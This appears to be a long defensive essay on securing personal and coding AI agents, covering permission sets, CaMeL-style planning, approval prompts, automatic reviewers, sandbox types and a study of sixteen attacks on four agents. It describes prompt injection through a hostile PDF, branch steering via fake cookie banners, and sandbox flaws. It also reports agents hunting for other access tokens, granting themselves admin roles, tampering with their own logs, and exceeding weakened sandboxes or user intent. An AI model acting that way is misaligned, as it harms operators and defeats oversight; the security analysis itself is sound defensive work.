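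| Read the PDFs | A tool that extracts text from files in that folder | The shell |
| Build the spreadsheet | A tool that writes rows of text and numbers to one file | Running code that the model wrote |
| Consult the model | Model calls that the gateway makes for it | Every other network address, and the access key itself |
| Finish | Ten minutes, or until the final reply if that comes sooner | Any access afterwards |

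The date range is wider than March because "March invoice" is ambiguous. Even so, the filter will miss a supplier who writes "amount due" instead of "invoice".

Mail providers rarely offer permission to read only the messages that match a filter, since a read-only login usually gives access to the whole mailbox. The operator would need a small program that holds the login and passes on only the matching messages. This program would be the reference monitor for mail, and it could be short enough for one person to check. It should take its filter from the operator's request before the agent reads anything. If the agent could change the filter later, instructions in a hostile message could lead it to search for password-reset links.

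The spreadsheet tool replaces the script that the agent wrote in the original example. It should accept only plain text and numbers, because a spreadsheet formula can contact a web address when someone opens the file.

With these permissions, the hidden instruction in the fifth email would fail, because the agent can't read the access keys or send anything. A false total or a criminal's bank details could still end up in the spreadsheet.

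When the agent's access to the mailbox expires, what it has already read isn't removed. In all 15 runs that tested this, Li and colleagues found fetched content in the session record after the task finished. So the operator would also have to delete that record or keep it where later sessions can't read it.

Few people would write such a table for every request. Saltzer and Schroeder list ease of use among their design principles because people routinely apply protections only if they are easy to use. Software could offer ready-made permission sets for common jobs, such as "read some mail and make a file".

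### "Sort out my computer"

Nobody can list in advance the permissions an agent needs for the request "sort out my computer". The request might mean deleting duplicate photographs, removing programs that start at login, installing updates or finding out why the fan is loud. The agent has to inspect the computer to find out which of these tasks are needed, and some of them may require administrator rights.

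An agent with every permission it might need would have full control of the computer, and its mistakes would then break no rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

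Least privilege can still work if the operator divides the job into stages. In the first stage, the agent may list file names, sizes and dates, but may not open or change anything. It then suggests tasks, and the operator chooses the removal of duplicate photographs. For that task, the agent may move files from the Pictures folder to a holding folder, which the operator empties a month later. This permission ends before the agent receives a separate one to remove start-up programs.

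By the end of the afternoon, the agent may have held nearly every permission on the laptop, but never all at once, so a mistake with the photographs can't affect the start-up programs. An attack could still carry over between stages, because a file name can contain text a stranger wrote. Each stage should therefore start in a new session that receives the operator's choice but not the earlier conversation.

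This makes the request somewhat less convenient, because the operator has to come back between stages. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that permissions set in advance may not fit a later situation. In an open-ended job, the operator, the model or a program that checks the model has to make new decisions along the way.

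### Accounts, credentials and sub-tasks

A separate user account gives the agent its own row in Anderson's table, but it restricts the agent only as much as the credentials stored in the account do. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error and then searched environment variables and settings files for other access tokens. If a file it could read had contained a token with full rights, the limits on its original token would have offered no protection.

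Credentials should also expire quickly. A token that lasts an hour is useless to somebody who finds it in a log a week later. An agent that is allowed to issue credentials may undo these precautions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude received a request for read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

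Tool allowlists apply the fail-safe default to the agent's actions, because the software refuses any tool that isn't on the list. One broad entry can defeat the list. An operator who permits Python, for example, permits any program the agent can write in it. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules permitted an interpreter such as Python. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, now ignores such rules.

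An operator can also divide duties between agents, so that one reads mail from strangers but can't send anything, and another sends messages but never reads that mail. If the first agent passes free text to the second, the text can include a hostile instruction. Passing only values in a fixed form, such as a date and an amount, removes most of that risk.

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only those of the parent's permissions that the sub-task needs. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents could write wherever their parents could. Delegation can also lose the record of what the user asked for. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives its parent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorized. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the work when the parent hands it over and again when the result comes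 back.

Permissions also have to end when the operator withdraws them, but the audit of OpenClaw found that long-running tasks sometimes kept theirs. Saltzer and Schroeder note that if a program is already using a file when its access is withdrawn, letting it finish may expose more data, while stopping it at once may leave the work half done. They also warn against relying on the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For an agent, this means checking permissions at every tool call and making sure that background processes stop. Credentials that expire within an hour limit the harm if either measure fails.

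### Making the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a hostile email from adding steps to a task by separating planning from reading. A planning model receives only the operator's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, which ordinary software runs. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools or alter the plan.

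For the invoices, the plan would be to search for messages, have the second model find the amount in each, and write the amounts to a spreadsheet. The hidden paragraph in the fifth email reaches only the second model. It could make that model return a wrong amount, but it couldn't make the agent send the access keys, because the plan has no step that sends them.

CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before each tool call. For instance, a rule could forbid sending email to an address that came from a stranger's PDF. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), these checks cover a gap in system-level permissions, since an agent allowed to send email can leak private data in a message that looks normal. The article also criticises CaMeL's plan language, a restricted form of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information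 can go.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with prompt injections, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it. CaMeL works badly when untrusted material determines the steps, as in "Do what my accountant asks in her last email". "Sort out my computer" comes close to this, because the next step depends on what the agent finds.

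Agents that work from screenshots seem even less suited to this design. A tool call such as "send email" has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a hostile site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. At each point, the quarantined model describes the screen, a check compares the description with a condition in the plan (such as "is a cookie banner visible?"), and the software follows the matching branch. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

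The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop. The table shows how many tasks each agent could still solve with protection, out of those it had solved without protection.

| Agent | Solved without protection | Protected, one attempt | Protected, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

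According to the paper's headline, the design retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance, but only with five attempts and some way of picking the successful one. An operator who makes one attempt should expect closer to 28 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the protected agents, because an unprotected agent might also fail some of these tasks on a second try.

The paper also claims a 19 per cent improvement for a small model, but this too depends on the number of attempts. Of the 339 tasks that software could score, UI-TARS solved 60 without protection. With protection and the help of a much larger planning model, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 in the best of three. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens.

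The protection is also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web normally includes a step that finds and closes the cookie banner. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The system allowed the click because it was in the plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking another model, stopped some versions of the attack but not all. More specific actions, such as transferring money, would be harder to exploit this way because the attacker would have to mislead the agent at several steps.

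This design's drawbacks look acceptable for mail and files, where it is clear what each tool does. But when an agent controls the screen, most single attempts currently fail under this design, so many operators would probably turn it off.

### Approval is consent

The operator can also read a plan written in advance and approve it before the agent acts. Unlike least privilege, which would prevent the agent from deleting the Documents folder at all, approval lets the agent delete it once someone says yes.

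An approval prompt doesn't reduce the agent's permissions. If the agent can reach a folder through a tool that doesn't require approval, or the operator has turned prompts off, nothing else protects the files. An agent that controls the mouse may also be able to click "Allow" itself, so the prompt should appear on a device the agent can't control, such as the operator's phone. Spoken approval is even weaker, because OpenClaw's wake-word mode doesn't verify who is speaking.

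Operators also need to understand what they are approving. Most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and some ask only "Allow this action?" Long commands are hard to interpret, and even a short one can give little indication of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information.

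In the same example, the approved action can differ from the one that runs, because the operator approves a file name and the agent or another program may change the file before it runs. Software could prevent this by recording the file's hash with the approval and refusing to run the file if the hash no longer matches. A broader approval, such as "don't ask again", covers later commands that the operator has never seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way after a refusal, so an operator who refuses a command may soon see a different one that does the same thing.

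### How people answer prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

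These testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with software, so it had an interest in reporting a low detection rate. The decline over a session may partly reflect a change in who was responding, since testers who click quickly reach their 50th prompt sooner. But even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which is too many for these objections to explain entirely.

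*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, which may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and see more prompts. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61 per cent may not hold for developers in general. It probably applies even less to people who use OpenClaw to manage their mail and have never read a shell command.

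Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing the code can't make up for this. A command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished program, just as correct invoice totals can give no sign that an access key was stolen.

### Software as the approver

One way to reduce approval prompts is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only before acting outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. Another way is to have software answer the prompts. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

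Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and sends riskier ones to a second model for review. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and withholds tool results because they could contain hostile text. According to Li and colleagues, Codex CLI's reviewer receives both tool results and the agent's justification, which gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

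In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

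In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "sort out my computer" could lead to the same mistake many times. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

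A reviewer helps most against prompt injection when the agent's underlying model is weak against it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attack attempts on each of several models. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent without auto mode. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

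OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature that changes who approves requests but leaves the sandbox's limits on files and network access the same. OpenAI tested the feature's safety partly on artificial cases because its own sessions contain too few dangerous ones. If the reviewer repeatedly refuses requests, the session is stopped so that the agent can't keep trying to get around the reviewer.

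An automatic reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, and auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same however long the sessions lasted. But the reviewer is a language model, so it can't meet Anderson's condition that people can analyse it completely. It is therefore better suited to screening actions that the agent's permissions already allow than to replacing those permissions.

### Rare and irreversible actions

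People engage with some requests for approval. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single permission prompts. This suggests that they read a plan before answering. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms users understand. The higher rate doesn't measure how well people catch harmful plans, since many of the rejections are probably about the approach rather than danger.

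*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agent asks for approval only before actions with larger consequences. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, where a changed settings file could alter the agent's own permissions.

For a personal agent, the same approach would mean no prompts for the invoice task, because the permission set already limits what can go wrong. In the second stage of "sort out my computer", moving photographs to a holding folder needs no prompt either, since the operator can move them back. Emptying that folder does need a prompt, which should give the number of files, their total size and a few examples, and state that nobody can recover them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether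 an action can be undone, so that users don't have to treat every deletion as equally risky.

Approval also works well for payments, because they are infrequent and hard to reverse. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs. A bank that asks for confirmation in its own phone app provides the second key, as long as the agent doesn't control the phone. The agent can't disguise the amount or the receiving account, because the app shows what the bank will actually pay. If an invoice has tricked the agent into using a criminal's account number, the operator can catch this only by comparing the number in the app with one from a source the agent hasn't touched.

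## What a sandbox contains and what it lets through

The permission set for the March invoices kept the agent out of the Documents folder, the shell and nearly every network address. A sandbox can enforce many of these limits from outside the agent, usually through the operating system. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that organises photographs. The agent can read and change files in the Pictures folder but can't upload them because it has no network access.

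Least privilege determines how much access the agent should get, while a sandbox enforces whatever limits the operator chose, even if they are too loose. For example, an operator could run an agent in a sandbox that contains their whole home folder, which would do little to protect their files. Giving the agent a read-only mail login, on the other hand, applies least privilege without a sandbox.

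Monitoring records what a program does without stopping it. When Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, they attached small programs to the Linux kernel to record events that showed whether an attack had worked, such as a write to a forbidden folder. An operator can use such a record to find and repair damage, as long as the agent can't change the record. In the same tests, an attacker could get three of the four agents to tamper with their own logs.

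### Four kinds of boundary

An operating system can restrict one program more tightly than the account it runs under. The program can still use the software installed in the user's normal environment, but the kernel blocks it from opening certain files or connections. Codex restricts the commands it runs this way. OpenAI chose this design because developers customise their laptops heavily, and recreating that set-up elsewhere takes work.

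A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. On a Mac or a Windows PC, the widely used container software Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which adds a second boundary.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine still needs a way to reach the host, such as a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* describes a feature that runs an agent in a virtual machine but lets it write to the working folder on the host.

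OpenClaw can run its commands on a separate computer over SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely. That computer doesn't share a kernel or a disk with the operator's laptop. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the software copies the agent's working folder to the separate computer once and doesn't automatically copy changes back. Network limits depend on how the operator has set up that computer.

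| Boundary | What enforces it | What it shares with the host | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a process | The host's kernel | The kernel, installed software and often many readable files | Whatever the user's account can reach |
| Container | The host's kernel, or a virtual machine's kernel on a Mac or PC | That kernel and any mounted folders | The user's files, or the whole host if the attacker gains root rights |
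| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The hardware and any shared folders | Whatever the hypervisor can reach on the host |
| Separate computer | Physical separation and the rules of the network | The network and any shared online accounts | Other devices that accept connections from it |

The type of sandbox often matters less than what the operator puts inside it. Strict limits on one process can give more protection than a virtual machine with access to the whole home folder.

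### Shared folders, copied logins and open networks

An operator can mount a host folder in a container, which makes the folder available inside it. OpenClaw warns that such folders bypass the sandbox's file limits. Its software blocks some of the most dangerous mounts, including system folders and common locations for access keys. It also blocks the socket that controls Docker, because a program that can send commands to Docker can usually take over the host. Mounting a folder as read-only prevents changes, but the agent can still read any passwords in it.

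An attack can also leave the sandbox through a writable folder after the agent has finished. In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent alters a small code-formatting program stored in the project folder. If the user's editor runs that program on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the user's normal rights. Git, which programmers use to track changes, might not list the alteration. Codex blocks some similar routes by making its own settings folder and Git's folder read-only.

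Copying files back has a similar effect. OpenClaw can use OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. In the default "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the working folder into the sandbox before each command and copies it back afterwards, so anything harmful in the folder reaches the host. In "remote" mode, changes to the folder stay in the sandbox.

OpenClaw doesn't pass the host's environment variables to commands in its container. An operator who wants a sandboxed skill to use an online service therefore has to supply an access key to the container. Other commands there may then be able to read the key, including a script that the model wrote after reading a hostile PDF. A mail login works from a virtual machine just as it does from the laptop, so running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't protect the mailbox.

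A container without a network connection can't upload anything, but it also can't fetch email. One compromise is to allow only certain destinations. GitLab, a company that hosts code, runs its agents in a sandbox that checks every network request against a list of allowed domains. Each added service expands what the agent could reach, because an agent that takes over the service can also use its connections.

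Such a list also controls only where data goes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that an agent allowed to contact a site isn't limited to one operation there. If an operator allows a file-sharing site so the agent can download invoices, the agent may also be able to upload them to an attacker's account there. Likewise, a filter that permits Telegram's servers doesn't distinguish between Telegram users. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend a second filter that controls which accounts the agent may contact.

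A sandbox may also fail to start without anyone noticing. If a GitLab job lacks the rights to create one, the agent runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since GitLab 19.6, administrators can make the job stop instead, although GitLab can't guarantee this for projects that use their own container images. An operator can check a sandbox by trying to open a forbidden file from inside it.

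Agents can exceed a sandbox's weak limits even without an attacker. In an Anthropic evaluation that Exame describes, some Claude models finished routine tasks by using resources outside the permitted area of deliberately weakened sandboxes.

### The March invoices inside a sandbox

Suppose the operator runs every OpenClaw session in a Docker container with the default limits. The container has no network connection, so the mail skill can't reach the mailbox and the task fails at the search. The operator then connects the container to the network and gives it the mail login.

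The agent finds the fifth email, and the model follows the instruction hidden in its PDF. The damage depends on the instruction and on which addresses the container can reach. Docker's ordinary network lets a container contact any internet address that the laptop can. A stricter set-up adds a filter that allows connections only to the mail server.

The table assumes that the sandbox has no flaws, the operator hasn't mounted any host folders and the agent can't run commands outside the sandbox. The mail login lets the agent read, delete and send mail.

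| Hidden instruction | No sandbox | Sandbox, open network | Sandbox, mail server only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the access keys in the home folder | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete the Documents folder | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Add a program that starts at login | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload the invoices to the attacker's website | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Forward the mailbox to the attacker | Possible | Possible | Possible |
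| Delete the mailbox | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Put a false total in the spreadsheet | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The sandbox protects the host's other files, which is a large improvement over the default set-up. It doesn't protect the mailbox, because the operator gave the agent access to it. Blocking the attacker's website doesn't keep the invoices private either, since the agent can email them through the permitted server. A read-only login would prevent the agent from sending that email.

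The model's provider also receives the invoices, because OpenClaw's gateway sends the model its input from outside the container, where the network limits don't apply.

By default, the container also has its own working folder, separate from the one with the agent's memory files. If the operator makes the memory folder writable so that the agent can keep notes, hostile text can again reach later sessions, including ones outside the sandbox.

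Finally, the operator has to take the spreadsheet out of the sandbox to use it, so any harmful formula in it would run on the laptop.

### OpenClaw's sandbox setting

OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists the sandbox as "off" by default, and TechSpot (2026) reported that this was still true of version 2.0, released in August. The short summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) mentions new features for skills and backups but no change to the sandbox, although a summary could easily omit one.

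An operator can choose between two other modes. "All" puts every session in a sandbox. "Non-main" sandboxes group chats and other side sessions but leaves the operator's main chat on the host. "Non-main" helps when the danger comes from people who write to the agent in a group. It gives much less protection against prompt injection, because the operator would normally ask for the invoices in the main chat, and the agent would then read the hostile PDF outside the sandbox.

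Even in "all" mode, the gateway and the plugins that run inside it stay on the host. An operator can also enable "elevated" commands, which bypass the sandbox. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says that it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

The default limits are fairly strict once the sandbox is on. The agent has no network connection and can't use the tools for the browser, the schedule or connected devices. These limits make some tasks harder to set up. The standard container image doesn't include Node, the JavaScript runtime that some skills need, and without a network connection the container can't download it.

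An operator can turn on a separate browser that runs in its own container. OpenClaw uses Chromium for this, which normally runs web pages in a sandbox. That sandbox needs kernel features the container lacks, so OpenClaw starts Chromium without it. A malicious page that exploits a flaw in Chromium would therefore have one less barrier to get through, and could reach any login stored in that container.

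Version 2.0 also lets several people work in the same agent session. An administrator decides who may read, suggest changes or take part. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the developers don't regard these controls as a security boundary, even when the sandbox is on.

### NemoClaw, Codex and Claude Code

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs all of OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox, including plugins that run in the gateway. OpenClaw's own sandbox setting covers only the tools.

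OpenShell also comes with a ready-made community sandbox for OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) lists what NemoClaw adds to it. NemoClaw filters out the host's sensitive environment variables and makes the agent's home folder read-only, except in a few places. It also removes compilers and a network tool that an intruder could use. The sandbox itself keeps the agent from changing its own settings, which all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could do in bypass mode.

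In Codex's default sandbox, commands can write only in the project folder and have no network access, but they can read most files that the user can. Programs need to read libraries stored all over the computer, so stricter limits on reading would break a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that commands may be able to read access keys. Without a network connection, a command can't upload a key directly, but anything it prints goes into the model's input.

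Claude Code can also restrict which files and network connections a command can use. When Anthropic introduced this sandbox in 2025, users had to turn it on. GitLab's sandbox is built on the same Anthropic software. It lets the agent write to its working folder and a temporary folder, but not read the folder that usually contains SSH keys.

Companies that run such agents combine the sandbox with other protections. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI uses Codex's sandbox together with monitoring, automatic review and separate identities for agents. The security company Sophos takes a stricter view in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, arguing that people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox without access to sensitive data. Under that rule, the agent couldn't do the invoice task, because it needs the mailbox, which contains sensitive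 data.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues ran the best available test of how much these boundaries stop. In spring 2026, they tried 16 attacks on each of four agents: OpenClaw 2026.4.15, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw. They used the recommended default settings where they could, so OpenClaw ran without its sandbox, but they turned on Nanobot's, as its documentation recommends.

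Each agent used Qwen3.5-122B, a model anyone can download, and ran in a virtual machine that was restored to a clean copy before every test. The attacker was either someone whose messages the agent already accepted or the author of a skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent. Some didn't apply because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

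| What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in extra commands or run downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's code and settings, or secrets on the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message strangers or open any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
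| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row covers the attacks that a sandbox should stop. Only two of 15 succeeded against the three sandboxed agents. One let an attacker change IronClaw's settings, and the other exposed NemoClaw's system prompt. The researchers attribute both to minor mistakes. In the other rows, attacks on the same three agents succeeded 23 times out of 28.

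NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside a sandbox, so comparing the two helps show what the sandbox changes. The sandbox stopped four of the five attacks in the third row, and NemoClaw's network filter kept the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses. All the other attacks, including those that read another user's data or sent messages to strangers, still worked because they used access that the agent had inside the sandbox.

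IronClaw runs its built-in tools in WebAssembly, a format for running code under tight restrictions, and allows connections only to listed addresses. But tools it reaches through a separate server run outside this sandbox. Pirch and colleagues argue that a sandbox gives full protection only if every action passes through it. In the tests, an attacker could still get IronClaw to open an arbitrary web address.

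OpenClaw's result of 16 out of 16 needs qualification. Several attacks involved one user stealing or changing another user's data, and OpenClaw doesn't promise to protect hostile users of the same gateway from each other. The researchers also didn't test OpenClaw with its sandbox turned on, so the result doesn't measure how well that sandbox works.

The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, and none of the five in the third row did. They hadn't adapted those attacks to the new model, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Changing the model made much less difference on IronClaw, where six of the seven attacks that had worked before still did. A cautious model can sometimes make up for a missing sandbox, but an operator can't check in advance which requests it will refuse.

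### Claw Chain

Sandboxes have flaws of their own. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four flaws, together called Claw Chain, that the data-security company reported to OpenClaw on 22 April. Two were in the code that connects OpenClaw to OpenShell. The software checked that a file was inside the sandbox and then opened it in a separate step, without checking that it was still the same file. An attacker could exploit the gap between the two steps to read or change files outside the sandbox.

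The other two flaws concerned permissions. One let a program on the same computer claim the owner's rights over the agent, because OpenClaw accepted the claim without checking it. The other, in the rules about which commands may run, could expose access keys stored in environment variables. Cyera warns that an attacker could combine the flaws to steal data and to take and keep control of the agent.

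Cyera rates the flaw that allowed changes to outside files 9.6 out of 10 for severity, while The Hacker News also lists a score of 6.3. OpenClaw's developers merged fixes the day after the report, and The Hacker News gives 2026.4.22 as the first safe version. Cyera doesn't mention any real attacks that used the flaws.

It is less clear whether NemoClaw had the same problem. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* says it did until the fix, because the flaws were in OpenClaw's own code, but Cyera's report doesn't mention NemoClaw. NemoClaw puts the gateway inside the sandbox, so files outside OpenClaw's inner limits aren't necessarily on the host.

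An attacker could use either file flaw only after getting code to run inside the sandbox, for instance through a malicious plugin or prompt injection. With the sandbox off, as it is by default in OpenClaw, the same code could already read and change the operator's files. The two flaws could therefore undo the file protection that OpenShell added, but they didn't expose more files than the default set-up did. Running the gateway under a separate user account would limit the damage from similar flaws in future.

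## The argument for sandboxing, premise by premise

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and the argument for reversing that has five premises:

1. The model will sometimes make a serious mistake or follow a hostile instruction.
2. The operator can't fully establish what the agent's code and skills will do.
3. The agent can do no more damage than its authority allows.
4. A limit enforced outside the model holds whatever the model decides.
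5. The agent can do enough useful work inside such a limit.

Therefore, full-control agents should run in a sandbox by default.

An unreliable model and unverifiable code are separate reasons to expect trouble, so only one has to be true for the argument to hold. The other three premises must all be true, and the argument also assumes that the protection is worth its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious failure, *L* the loss without a sandbox, *S* the loss with one, and *C* the yearly cost of running the sandbox, including the value of the work it prevents. The sandbox is worth its cost if *p*(*L* − *S*) > *C*.

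Suppose a freelancer would lose €10,000 if an agent deleted her files and leaked her access keys, and a sandbox would cut that loss to €2,000. If the sandbox takes her five hours a year, worth €300, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a failure is above 3.75 per cent. Nobody knows that chance for ordinary users, so people who accept all five premises can still disagree about the conclusion.

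### Models are improving

The success rate of prompt injections has fallen to 0.2 per cent for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, low enough that an operator might reasonably stop worrying about them. In early 2026, Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* already included the choice of model among its safety rules for home users. It recommended Claude Opus 4.5, which the security firm considered the best at spotting injections.

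But that protection depends on the model, so an operator who switches OpenClaw to a cheaper one loses it, while a sandbox stays in place. Operators will probably also give a more reliable agent access to more. If the failure rate falls to a tenth but the agent can access ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same.

Injection rates also don't count ordinary mistakes, such as the one that cleared Summer Yue's inbox. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covered both dangers in interim advice on 20 August 2026. It warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also advised organisations to consider repeating critical instructions during long tasks, because compaction can remove them, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

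### Experts can audit reputable projects

An operator who can't read OpenClaw's code can rely on people who have read it. Trail of Bits found no critical flaws in the code. A careful operator can also install only well-documented skills. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists signs of a trustworthy skill, such as public source code, a known publisher and a verifiable build record.

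These checks reduce the risk, but they apply only to code that already exists. OpenClaw's code changes hundreds of times a day, and the agent writes new scripts as it works. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) therefore recommends treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials.

The sandbox is also software that the operator can't fully check. But it relies on an operating system that the operator has to trust anyway, and that system has had far more scrutiny than a newly published skill.

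Whether an operator trusts the code affects where the sandbox has to go. OpenClaw's own sandbox doesn't cover plugins, so an operator who fears a malicious plugin needs something like NemoClaw, which does cover them.

Greenberg quotes earlier, stricter NCSC guidance that an agent isn't ready for use if its operator can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. If the operator must be able to do all three, no agent built on a language model is ready, because nobody can fully explain what such a model will do. People who argue for sandboxing accept this and rely on containment to limit the consequences.

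### Much of the harm goes through accounts

The premise that an agent's authority limits the damage it can do is true almost by definition, because that authority includes everything the agent can do with its logins. The one exception is when a person uses their own authority to act on the agent's output. For example, an agent with no access to a bank can put a criminal's account number in a spreadsheet, and the operator may then pay the criminal.

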